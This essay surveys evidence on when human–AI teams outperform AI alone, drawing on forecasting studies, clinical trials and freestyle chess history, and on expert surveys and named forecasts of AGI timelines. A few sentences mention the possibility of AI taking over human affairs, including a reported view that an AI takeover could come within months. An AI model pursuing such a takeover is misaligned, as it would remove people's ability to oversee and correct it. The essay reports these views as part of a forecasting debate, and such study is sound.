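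Teams of people and AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone on CentaurEval, a programming test. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, cite results in which the AI alone solved 0.67% of the problems, people alone 18.89% and teams 31.11%. The test was designed for collaboration, so the results are evidence that there are problems on which teams do better, but little evidence of how common those problems are in ordinary programming.

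### Forecasters

Forecasting suits comparisons of people and AI because neither can look up the answer. For *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) recruited adults in Berkeley, California, and put 78 of them into teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI and 14 had access to one of four language models. Each team discussed ten questions about economics, business or international relations from the betting site Polymarket, and each member then gave a probability. The models also answered all 30 questions alone.

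Ming scored the forecasts by their average squared error, multiplied by 100. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 25. After the experiment, Ming grouped the people who had AI by how they had used it.

| Forecaster | People | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Four models alone, average | – | 5.5 |
| Best models alone (GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro) | – | 4.6 |
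| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to confirm their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| Polymarket's odds | – | 3.5 |

Nine people did better than any of the models and nearly as well as the market. This is the study's most striking result but also its weakest, because the group is tiny and Ming identified it afterwards. Team members also talked to one another, so the nine results are not fully independent. The study also did not fix when people made their forecasts relative to changes in the market's odds, so anyone who forecast later may have had better information.

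Sorting the participants also makes it harder to see how the whole group did. The 42 people with AI had an average error of about 13.6, slightly better than people without AI and far worse than the models alone. A company that gave its staff a chatbot would get that average, unless it knew in advance who would use it well. The people who sought confirmation did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question.

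Ming calls the study a pilot and is preparing a larger one. Among its participants who used AI, general mental ability hardly predicted accuracy, but the ability to take another's perspective predicted it modestly. Riedl and Weidmann provide some support for this, finding that people who were better at inferring what the AI knew benefited more from it but were no better at solving problems alone. Perhaps people could learn this skill. In a separate group of 30, Ming tried a model that asked questions and withheld its answers. The share of people who reasoned back and forth rose from 21% to 30%, but users rated their satisfaction with the model at only one or two out of ten.

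A market can also combine people and machines without asking anyone to judge the machine's advice. PREreview, a site for reviews of new research, describes six markets from April 2023 in which 97 researchers and a set of trading programs bet on whether published findings would hold up when repeated. The mixed markets mostly matched or beat markets of programs alone. But each field had only five findings to predict, and only three of the six also had a market of people alone.

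### Doctors

Medicine has the most three-way comparisons, and in most of them the AI alone did best. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

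In later trials, AI again improved doctors' performance, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone. According to *AI Consilium*, GPT-4 improved physicians' treatment decisions in a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, and AI improved diagnosis in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, whether doctors saw its opinion before or after forming their own. The team did not reliably beat the AI alone in either trial. *RareLens* (2026) reports the same pattern for rare diseases. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten suitable peer-reviewed studies by mid-2025, and those that also tested AI alone did not consistently favor the team.

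Khosravi and Huo reanalysed 8,723 judgements by clinicians about chest X-rays and possible melanomas, in six settings. In every setting, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it but worse than the AI alone, even when those reading X-rays had the patient's medical history. The scoring rewards well-judged probabilities, so part of the AI's lead may come from confidence levels that better matched its accuracy.

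Doctors sometimes knew things that the AI missed. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 physicians cases that general doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians with GPT-5.4 made better plans than those without it but still scored below leading models alone. They exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average, and often left out good advice it had given them. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own plans or the advice GPT-5.4 gave them.

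The largest trial did not test AI alone. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan.

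| Result | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. But according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, so AI replaced a good deal of human work while the results improved. The trial can't show whether AI and radiologists together did better than AI alone would have. But it tests an arrangement that most laboratory experiments left out, in which AI allocates the work and radiologists don't have to double-read every scan.

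### If AI improves and people do not

The formula for disagreements shows how a person's task changes as the AI gets better. The table assumes that the person's accuracy stays at 81%, as with the bird photographs.

| AI's accuracy | Cases where only the person is right | Correct picks needed to beat the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 81% | 15.4% | 50% |
| 90% | 8.1% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 0.08% | 99.6% |

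As an AI improves, a person can add less to its accuracy, and it becomes harder to judge when to overrule it. If the AI is 99% accurate, someone who overrules it wrongly in more than about one in 25 disagreements makes the combined result worse. On a fixed task, one would therefore expect teams to outperform the AI at first, then fall behind it, and finally match it once people stop overruling it. The experiments are consistent with this sequence, but they mostly compare different tasks rather than follow one task over time.

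Combining the answers by calculation avoids the problem of judgement. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements statistically. Yet the gain still shrinks. If both estimate a number with independent, unbiased errors, the best weighted average has a smaller expected squared error than the AI alone, by a share

V_A / (V_A + V_H)

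where V_A and V_H are the AI's and the person's expected squared errors. When the two are equal, the person halves the error. When the AI's is a tenth of the person's, adding the person removes 9% of it, and when it is a hundredth, 1%. A hospital might still pay for that last 1%, but in most work it would not cover the cost of the person's time.

These calculations assume that people and AI keep doing the same tasks and that their errors are unrelated. If AI fails mainly on unusual cases that people find easy, people will remain useful for longer. People can also move on to problems that AI handles badly, as in CentaurEval, or supply facts that the AI lacks, such as what a patient wants. But if people lose skill by relying on AI, as the Polish doctors may have done, h falls while a rises and the team loses its advantage sooner.

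## How long human–AI teams have outperformed AI alone

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) was willing to concede that machines would eventually do most thinking better than people. Until then, he expected a "fairly long interim" in which the main intellectual advances would come from people and machines working closely together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily useful thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

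He expected people to set the goals, form hypotheses, judge the results and deal with very unlikely situations, while computers did the routine work between decisions. In 1957 he had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparations like looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He distinguished this partnership from "semi-automatic" systems, in which people do whatever engineers have failed to automate, and so can improve on the machine alone only until the engineers automate that work too.

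### Freestyle chess

Chess has the longest record of people, machines and teams competing at the same task. Chess programs, or engines, were still not far ahead of the best players after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2003 Kasparov tied two matches against engines running on commercially available servers, as he recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books). By then he had also promoted a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer. He played the first such match in León, Spain, in June 1998, according to a history of the game by Ozymandias (2019), a regular competitor. No engine played on its own at León, so those matches can't show whether the grandmasters added anything to the engines' play.

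A 2005 online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any kind of help and also admitted engines playing alone. Each side had an hour, plus 15 seconds a move. Hydra, a specially built chess computer, entered in two versions, with 16 and 32 processors, and neither reached the quarter-finals. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players using computers. The only engine playing alone in the quarter-finals lost badly to a grandmaster with a weaker machine. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that the strongest player on the planet was "a GM armed with a computer".

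Four days later two amateurs from New Hampshire won the tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1,685 and 1,398, and some of the grandmasters they competed against were rated about 1,000 points higher. Without computers, that difference means odds of roughly 300 to one against the weaker player. The amateurs used three computers and four engines, and beat a team of two strong players 2.5 to 1.5 in the final. So people added something in 2005, but much of it was skill in running the engines rather than in playing chess.

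Unattended engines soon did better. In June 2007 Rybka, running unattended on 32 processors, came first among 112 entrants in the main event of the sixth tournament. About half the entrants let an engine play automatically, and so did five of the ten who qualified for the final, though one of those five switched to centaur play for the last few games. Lone engines therefore qualified about as often as centaurs. In *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, Nickel (2007) reports that many players wanted longer games, mainly because these might give people a better chance. The organizers had already lengthened the games once, in 2006, after four lone engines reached a final.

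Centaurs recovered in the final three weeks later, taking the top four places while the 32-processor machine came sixth (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). One opponent led the machine into an opening he had prepared, then made a sacrifice whose purpose became clear only beyond the number of moves the engine could look ahead. The engine resigned on move 26. The result slightly overstates the centaurs' success, because the player who came fourth worked as a centaur in only two of his nine games.

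The quality of the moves is equally hard to interpret. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer chess expert Kenneth Regan, used a later and stronger engine, Stockfish 4, to grade freestyle games and engine games from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the engines' errors. Some engines had more time per game, which may have helped them.

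### When people stopped helping

The sponsor withdrew after the eighth tournament in April 2008, and Ozymandias counts only three sponsored events worth mentioning in the following decade. Most accounts of how the team period ended therefore rely on very little play.

Tyler Cowen, an economist who had used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work, thought in 2013 that human–engine teams might soon lose their advantage over engines alone. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) cites a discussion among players on a computer chess forum. They broadly agreed that people needed time to improve on an engine. In games of 30 or 60 seconds, people had not helped for years. With 90 minutes a game, the best teams had beaten engines around 2008, but some players doubted that they still did. With a day for each move, people still helped. On this view, teams lose their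 advantage sooner in fast games than in slow ones.

The next large tournament, a 2014 round robin of 30 players with 90 minutes a game, suggested that the doubters were slightly early. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against lone engines, drawn 59 and lost 13. Two equal sides would produce a gap as large as this 55.7% score by luck about one time in 15. The centaurs also had White more often, and scored 65% with White but about 44% with Black. With equal colours they would have scored about 54%, a lead of about 30 rating points.

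Even this small lead depended on the opponent's hardware. The centaurs won four games, lost four and drew 22 against a private engine that two entrants ran on unusually powerful computers. They scored 58% against all the other engines. By 2014, spending money on processors apparently improved a player's results about as much as good judgement did.

Centaurs had lost their lead by 2017. Ozymandias's *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* gives results from a tournament with the same prize fund, separating the games each entrant played as a centaur from those left to an engine. After about 20 rounds, centaurs had scored 209.5 points from 425 games, or 49%. This is weak evidence on its own, because the tournament paired players with similar scores, which pulls everyone towards 50%. The official records also sometimes gave the wrong mode of play. But engines held the first two places among those who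 had played every round, and about 89% of games ended in draws, which left people little to improve.

AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, beat the chess engine Stockfish in December 2017. Cowen wrote that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to a human–AI team (Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017)). But no such team took part in AlphaZero's match, so the result did not show that a person couldn't help an engine play better.

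| Date given for the end | Basis | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | A lone engine won a qualifying event | It came sixth in the final |
| 2013–14 | Players' opinions about 90-minute games | Centaurs were slightly ahead in 2014 |
| 2017 | Centaurs and engines scored about the same | A competitor's own tables, with most games drawn |
| 2017–18 | AlphaZero beat Stockfish | No centaur played |

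For chess games of an hour or two, the latest evidence that people helped engines comes from 2014, and the first direct evidence that they did not comes from 2017. Counting from the León match in 1998, teams had the advantage for 16 to 19 years, close to Licklider's guess. Counting from 2005, they had it for 9 to 12 years, though 2005 is only when a big tournament first let engines play alone against teams.

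In Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), Cowen suggested that people might become useful again once several programs rivalled AlphaZero, because they could compare the programs' advice and investigate disagreements between them. Several strong engines with different styles later appeared, and choosing between them became worthwhile again. But by 2024 a program was making the choice, as Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports.

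### Go and correspondence chess

Human–AI teams outperformed AI alone for a much shorter time in Go than in chess, if they ever did. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the writer Gwern, who estimated that this period lasted a year at best in Go, compared with "barely a decade" in chess. AlphaGo lost a game to Lee Sedol in 2016 after misjudging a position, and a partner of Lee's strength might have noticed the mistake. Gwern thought that any human partner would have been a liability by 2017, when AlphaGo's successor played Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Nobody ran freestyle tournaments in Go, so this estimate is based on how far ahead the programs were.

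Correspondence chess is at the other extreme, because players have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, still sees a role for people. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (Edwards, 2023), he describes steering games as White towards fixed pawn structures that allow long manoeuvring, even when the engine evaluates the position as exactly equal. Yet in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* he credits "considerable fortune", and he finished with only two more wins than losses, compared with 12 more for Hans Berliner in the fifth championship.

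Nearly all games at the top level of correspondence chess now end in draws. According to CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, 75% of games in the 25th world championship final were draws, as were 93% in the 30th, where only nine of 136 games had a winner. If perfect play leads to a draw, as these results suggest, a person can't add much to a machine that almost never loses. Organizers have started to experiment with the scoring. Under one system, which readers discuss in the comments on ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same*, a player who draws with more material gets three points and the opponent gets one.

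The championships also have no entrant that simply plays the engine's first choice, so Edwards's title doesn't show that he was better than an engine alone, though he may have been better than his rivals at working with engines.

### Three periods and a fixed budget

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) generalized the history of chess into a model with three periods. In the human period, people are far better than AI. In what they call the cyborg period, human–AI teams are far better than either people or AI alone. In the AI period, AI is far better than people and about as good as a team. Each field can therefore have two transitions, one into the cyborg period and one out of it.

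Kulveit and Hadshar think some fields may never reach the AI period, while others may have a very short team period or skip it. They think the order in which fields move through these periods matters, because progress in one field affects the others. For example, if AI takes over AI research before it helps people to coordinate, people would face much more capable machines without better ways to agree on what to do about them. They also argue that teams could have great influence during a short team period, and that people should practise for it in fields where automation is already advanced.

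"Far better" is vague, and one participant in the discussion of the model offered a definition based on cost. Suppose somebody has $1,000 to spend on a project and wants the best result. In the human period, all of it should go to human labour. In the team period, it should be split between people and AI, and both should still get a share even if the price of either changed about tenfold. In the AI period, all of it should go to AI, because spending even one dollar on a person would make the result worse.

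This definition deals with the common argument that a team can never be worse than its AI because the person can always accept the AI's answer. A person who does that adds nothing and still has to be paid. The definition also fits the 2014 tournament, where better hardware cancelled out the centaurs' lead. Even an AI that did all the work would need to know what people want from a project, and the proposal leaves open whether those people count as part of the team.

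### Software in 2026

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells coding agents, said on a podcast that software engineers and AI were in a "centaur phase" that might be "very brief" (Slashdot, *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, citing Business Insider). He based the comparison on chess, where he said teams had been best 15 to 20 years earlier and machines had since surpassed them entirely. In the tournaments, however, lone engines drew level with teams but did not overtake them.

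Readers of the Slashdot report disagreed about how good the agents were. One used Claude every day and found it was improving faster than expected, but still corrected it every five minutes. Another let AI write only six or seven lines at a time. A third had translated whole programs into another language in an evening, and thought the complainers were using the tools badly. Anyone can post such comments, so they are weak evidence. But if an agent needs correcting every five minutes, a person can still improve its work, which is what Amodei meant by a centaur phase. The complaints therefore count only against his forecast that the phase will soon end.

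In autumn 2026, human–AI teams still outperformed AI alone in AI research, since Anthropic's models needed people for the most important parts of training a model. On METR's coding tasks, where models already match skilled people, a person may add little. Software is too broad a field for the teams' advantage to end everywhere at once, just as it ended at different times in fast and slow chess.

The economist Arnold Kling gives a general reason to expect that human–AI teams will outperform AI alone only briefly. "Humans only get better slowly, and computers get better rapidly," he writes in *Computers win the race*, so a machine that has nearly caught up will soon be well ahead. If people remain useful until the machine leads them by some fixed margin, the team period lasts for that margin divided by the machine's rate of improvement, and doubling the rate halves the period. Chess engines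 took three decades to cross the human range, and AI is improving at programming much faster than that. But the margin could be far wider in programming, where people can contribute in more ways.

### When the remaining tasks are valuable

Coey (2026) models what happens to people while some of those contributions remain. A job consists of tasks A, which AI can do, and bottleneck tasks B, which it cannot. Output is

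Y = min(A, B)

so doing more of A is useless without more of B. In Coey's view B includes knowing what to make, and also winning people's trust and getting them to agree.

Suppose a programmer spends half the week writing code and half on communication. Halving the communication time raises output by a third. If AI cuts the coding time to zero, halving the communication time doubles output. So as AI gets better at one task, people who do the other become more valuable, but the reward for automating that other task also grows. Coey expects the bottlenecks to be removed one by one until human–AI teams no longer outperform AI alone. The choice between chess engines was one such bottleneck. In Licklider's more extreme case, a machine that instantly did the work that filled 85% of his hours would let him do 6.7 times as much, and only the other 15% would then limit him.

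The budget test gives an awkward result for Coey's model. In the table, each unit of output needs one task of each kind, and a person charges $1 to do the B task.

| Situation | Units for $1,000 | Share spent on people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI does A for $1 | 500 | 50% |
| AI does A for 10 cents | 909 | 91% |
| AI does A for 1 cent | 990 | 99% |
| AI does A and B for 1 cent each | 50,000 | 0% |

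In this model, as AI gets cheaper, the share of spending that goes to people rises towards 100%, then drops to zero when AI learns the last task. Someone who judged a field's progress by spending would conclude that people were becoming more important until they were no longer needed. The model is extreme in allowing no substitution between the two kinds of task. If doing one kind better can make up for doing the other worse, the human share could fall gradually instead.

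### How far chess is a guide

In chess, choosing moves is the whole job, so once engines chose well enough, people had nothing left to do. The rules are fixed, the winner is obvious, and the players' goals don't change during the game. A programmer's customers, however, change their minds, and two people can disagree about whether a finished program is any good. Someone still has to settle such questions, at least until people trust an AI to do it. Collins, in *A New Useless Class?*, calls it overly simplistic to extrapolate from freestyle chess, and a reader of Gwern's prediction similarly doubted that games with complete information and limited options could represent all human work.

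Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had generalized from chess in the same way while human–AI teams were winning. That is a fair criticism of them, but it doesn't justify the generalization. Freestyle chess was also poor evidence for the earlier claim that people would always have a role alongside machines.

Some of the differences favour AI. AlphaZero could learn from millions of games against itself because each game had a clear result, and AI companies now train on code in a similar way wherever a program can check whether the code works. Gwern also thinks that engines would have overtaken teams sooner if companies had not largely lost interest in computer chess after Deep Blue, and companies are still interested in software. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, teams already did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, so many fields may never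 have had much of a period in which teams did best, at least under the usual arrangement where AI advises and a person decides.

Chess also had public tournaments that anyone could enter with an unattended engine, but the date when human–engine teams stopped outperforming engines alone is still uncertain by about three years. Few employers compare the results of an AI alone and a team on the same work. Without that comparison, people could keep checking an AI's work for years after their corrections had stopped improving it.

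## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

Licklider could only guess how long people and machines would work as partners, and other researchers have hoped to do better by pooling many experts' guesses. In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long computers would take to show adult human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that 1% answered 10 years, 17% answered 20, 19% answered 50 and 25% answered more than 50. Michie also asked about the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who replied thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial.

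Experts were no more hopeful a generation later. At a 2006 conference marking the field's 50th anniversary, 41% of the 123 people who voted thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

### Surveys since 2012

For their survey in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people and got 170 replies. The largest group of respondents, 72 people, came from AGI conferences and had chosen to work towards human-level machines. Their median date for such machines was 2040, while the most-cited authors in AI gave 2050.

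Later surveys went to authors at the main machine-learning conferences, a less self-selected group. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which 21% of the authors answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of a new sample and a follow-up of people from the 2016 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the surveys of 2022 and 2023.

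| Survey | Replies | What machines must be able to do | Year with a 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2019, new sample | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| 2019, repeated panel | 49 | As in 2016 | 2076 (2062 when first asked) |
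| 2022 | 738 | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | As in 2016 | 2047 |

The 2012–13 definition is the easiest to meet, which partly explains why its forecast date is early. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys share a definition, so they are the best guide to how opinion changed. Their forecast date moved by one year in the six years to 2022 and by 13 years in the next 14 months. The 2022 survey closed almost four months before ChatGPT appeared.

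Before ChatGPT, researchers had, if anything, become more cautious. Zhang and colleagues asked 49 people twice, and the group's second date was 14 years later than its first, although a change that size could be due to chance in so small a group. Researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of 18 narrower tasks from the 2016 survey.

Newer surveys mostly ask about other things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a regularly surveyed panel. In April and May 2026, both the experts and the superforecasters expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. Researchers also seem less comfortable with the pace. In 2023, 35% of them said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving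 systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the respondents to a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

### How the wording changes the answer

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task, and others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but the researchers' estimates put it about 70 years later.

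| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the occupations question drew later dates than the tasks question. Before answering the occupations question, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may make automation seem harder than reading the phrase "every task" does. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

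The 2016 answers about AI researchers are especially hard to reconcile with the rest. The median forecast for automating the job of AI researcher was 80 years away among people educated in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. Yet researchers as a whole gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task, which includes AI research, within 45 years. Good's feedback loop depends on machines doing AI research, so anyone who took the job forecasts seriously would have given an intelligence explosion less than even odds before the 2090s.

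A subtler change in wording also has a large effect. Half the people in each survey gave the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The others gave its chance of happening within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, people given the first version put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those given the second put it 34 years away. That difference is larger than the shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. The shift was still real, because even the 34-year forecast was shorter than the 2022 average of 37 years across both versions.

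Analysts then have to turn three numbers per person into a single curve for the group. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves require judgement. Zhang and colleagues combined the 2016 answers by a different method and got 2058 instead of the original paper's 2061, a small difference. But their date for AI writing a bestselling novel was 2059, ten years later than the original paper's.

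Forecasts also varied with where researchers had studied. In 2016, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. The number of citations a researcher had made no clear difference. If the forecasts came from expertise, one would expect citations to matter more than where someone studied.

### What researchers expect after parity

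Several surveys also asked what would happen once machines had reached the human level. The table gives the median probabilities.

| Event after parity | 2012–13 survey | 2023 survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines far better than everyone at most or all professions, within 2 years | 10% | 10% |
| The same, within 30 years | 75% | 60% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide, within 2 years | – | 20% |
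| The same, within 30 years | – | 80% |

Hardly anyone thought machines would stop at the human level, but few expected them to far surpass it immediately. The 2012–13 group put the chance of machines doing so at 75% within 30 years. A constant yearly chance adding up to that figure would give about 9% in the first two years, almost exactly the group's own estimate, so these answers don't suggest that people expected an explosion right after parity. The most-cited authors gave lower estimates of 5% within two years and 50% within 30.

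Respondents were more receptive when the survey set out the argument. In 2022 and 2023 it described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and, in under five years, makes technological progress more than ten times as fast. The median answer was that this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. That can be consistent with the 20% in the table, because AI might reach parity well before it does nearly all research, and the argument allows almost five years rather than two.

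In 2023, 60% of surveyed researchers said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and 17% said it had been slower. In 2016 the figures were 67% and 10%, but half of those respondents had been in the field for six years or less.

None of these questions concerns how fast people will improve. They compare "unaided machines" with "human workers" without specifying whether the workers can use AI. A respondent who imagined workers with the latest AI should have given a later date than one who imagined them without it, but there is no way to tell which assumption each respondent made.

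### Named forecasts in 2026

By late 2026 the best-known individual forecasts were much earlier than any survey's median. They also refer to different events.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in November 2026. Legg means a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, which is a much lower bar than rediscovering general relativity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND,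 reports that Dario Amodei predicted at Davos in January 2026 that models would perform like Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

All three men lead or helped found companies that build AI, and predicting an early date helps such companies raise money. They also see new models before the public does.

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, defines its milestones more carefully. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), every author expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company has one when it would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. Because this definition compares the AI with unaided people, a company could pass the threshold while its human researchers were still improving on what the AI did alone.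 The same authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The group's dates have moved considerably. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, their most likely year, though their medians were later. At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated programming was late 2029. By April 2026 it was mid-2028, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than he had thought (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes in August. METR then reported on Anthropic in November.

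Lifland and colleagues take METR's estimates to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Their simpler methods extend recent trends in research skill, the share of work AI does, and how much AI speeds up staff. These methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup.

Other forecasters also changed their minds after the same report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because an error in METR's central estimate would make all these forecasts wrong in the same direction, and outsiders can't fully check that estimate.

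### Researchers who reject the dates

Some leading researchers think nobody can date these events. In January 2022 the newspaper La Presse printed a claim that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, replied in an essay, *Superintelligence*, that there was no consensus among researchers about future progress and "no scientific basis" for such predictions. Research can stall for decades, as the attempt to unify the forces of physics has, or advance suddenly after a breakthrough, as AI did with deep learning. He thought more precise predictions deserved less trust.

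Bengio accepted that people could build machines more intelligent than themselves, but he doubted that such machines would be wildly more intelligent, because the difficulty of many computing problems grows exponentially with their size.

By October 2026 he was among 22 scholars, including Geoffrey Hinton, who warned that an intelligence explosion was closer than people imagined. Sina's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026) reports their warning that AI might compress a year of its own progress into five weeks, about ten times the present pace. This is a large change in his view of speed but not quite a retraction, since one can believe that an intelligence explosion might happen soon and still think nobody can name the year.

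Yann LeCun, another founder of deep learning, is willing to give a date for human-level AI but argues that language models can't reach it because they have no model of the world, no sensory experience and no ability to plan. He is working on a different design. Sarma and colleagues quote him in 2024 as expecting human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later possibilities. Although he is one of the best-known sceptics, that is earlier than 2047, the typical researcher's forecast a year before. His objection may still be right about language models trained only on text, but models trained by reinforcement learning have since gone well beyond what many people thought the design allowed.

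### Sixty years of early dates

Most forecasts of human-level AI that can now be checked gave dates that were far too early. Most of the examples below come from the *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026); Vinge's date is from his 1993 essay, and Kurzweil's are from his books.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Took 39 years |
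| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines will do any work a man can do within 20 years | Wrong |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not before 2000 | Wrong |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers will have humanlike abilities by around 2010 | Wrong |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, not before 2005 or after 2030 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
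| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Human intelligence vastly expanded by merging with AI by 2045 | Open |

Simon was an economist and AI pioneer who later won a Nobel prize, so the errors can't be blamed on ignorance of the field. But these forecasts are a poor sample for estimating how often forecasters are wrong. The *Archive* collects failures, and people repeat Simon's prediction because it failed so badly. In Michie's survey, taken seven years after Simon's forecast, very few respondents expected human-level machines within a decade, and the most common answer among those who gave a number was more than 50 years.

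In 1998, Moravec expected cheap machines to match his estimate of the brain's computing power in the 2020s, and the better graphics cards of this decade come close. But he was wrong to expect machines' abilities to improve as fast as their hardware, because programs for many tasks also needed new methods and enormous amounts of data.

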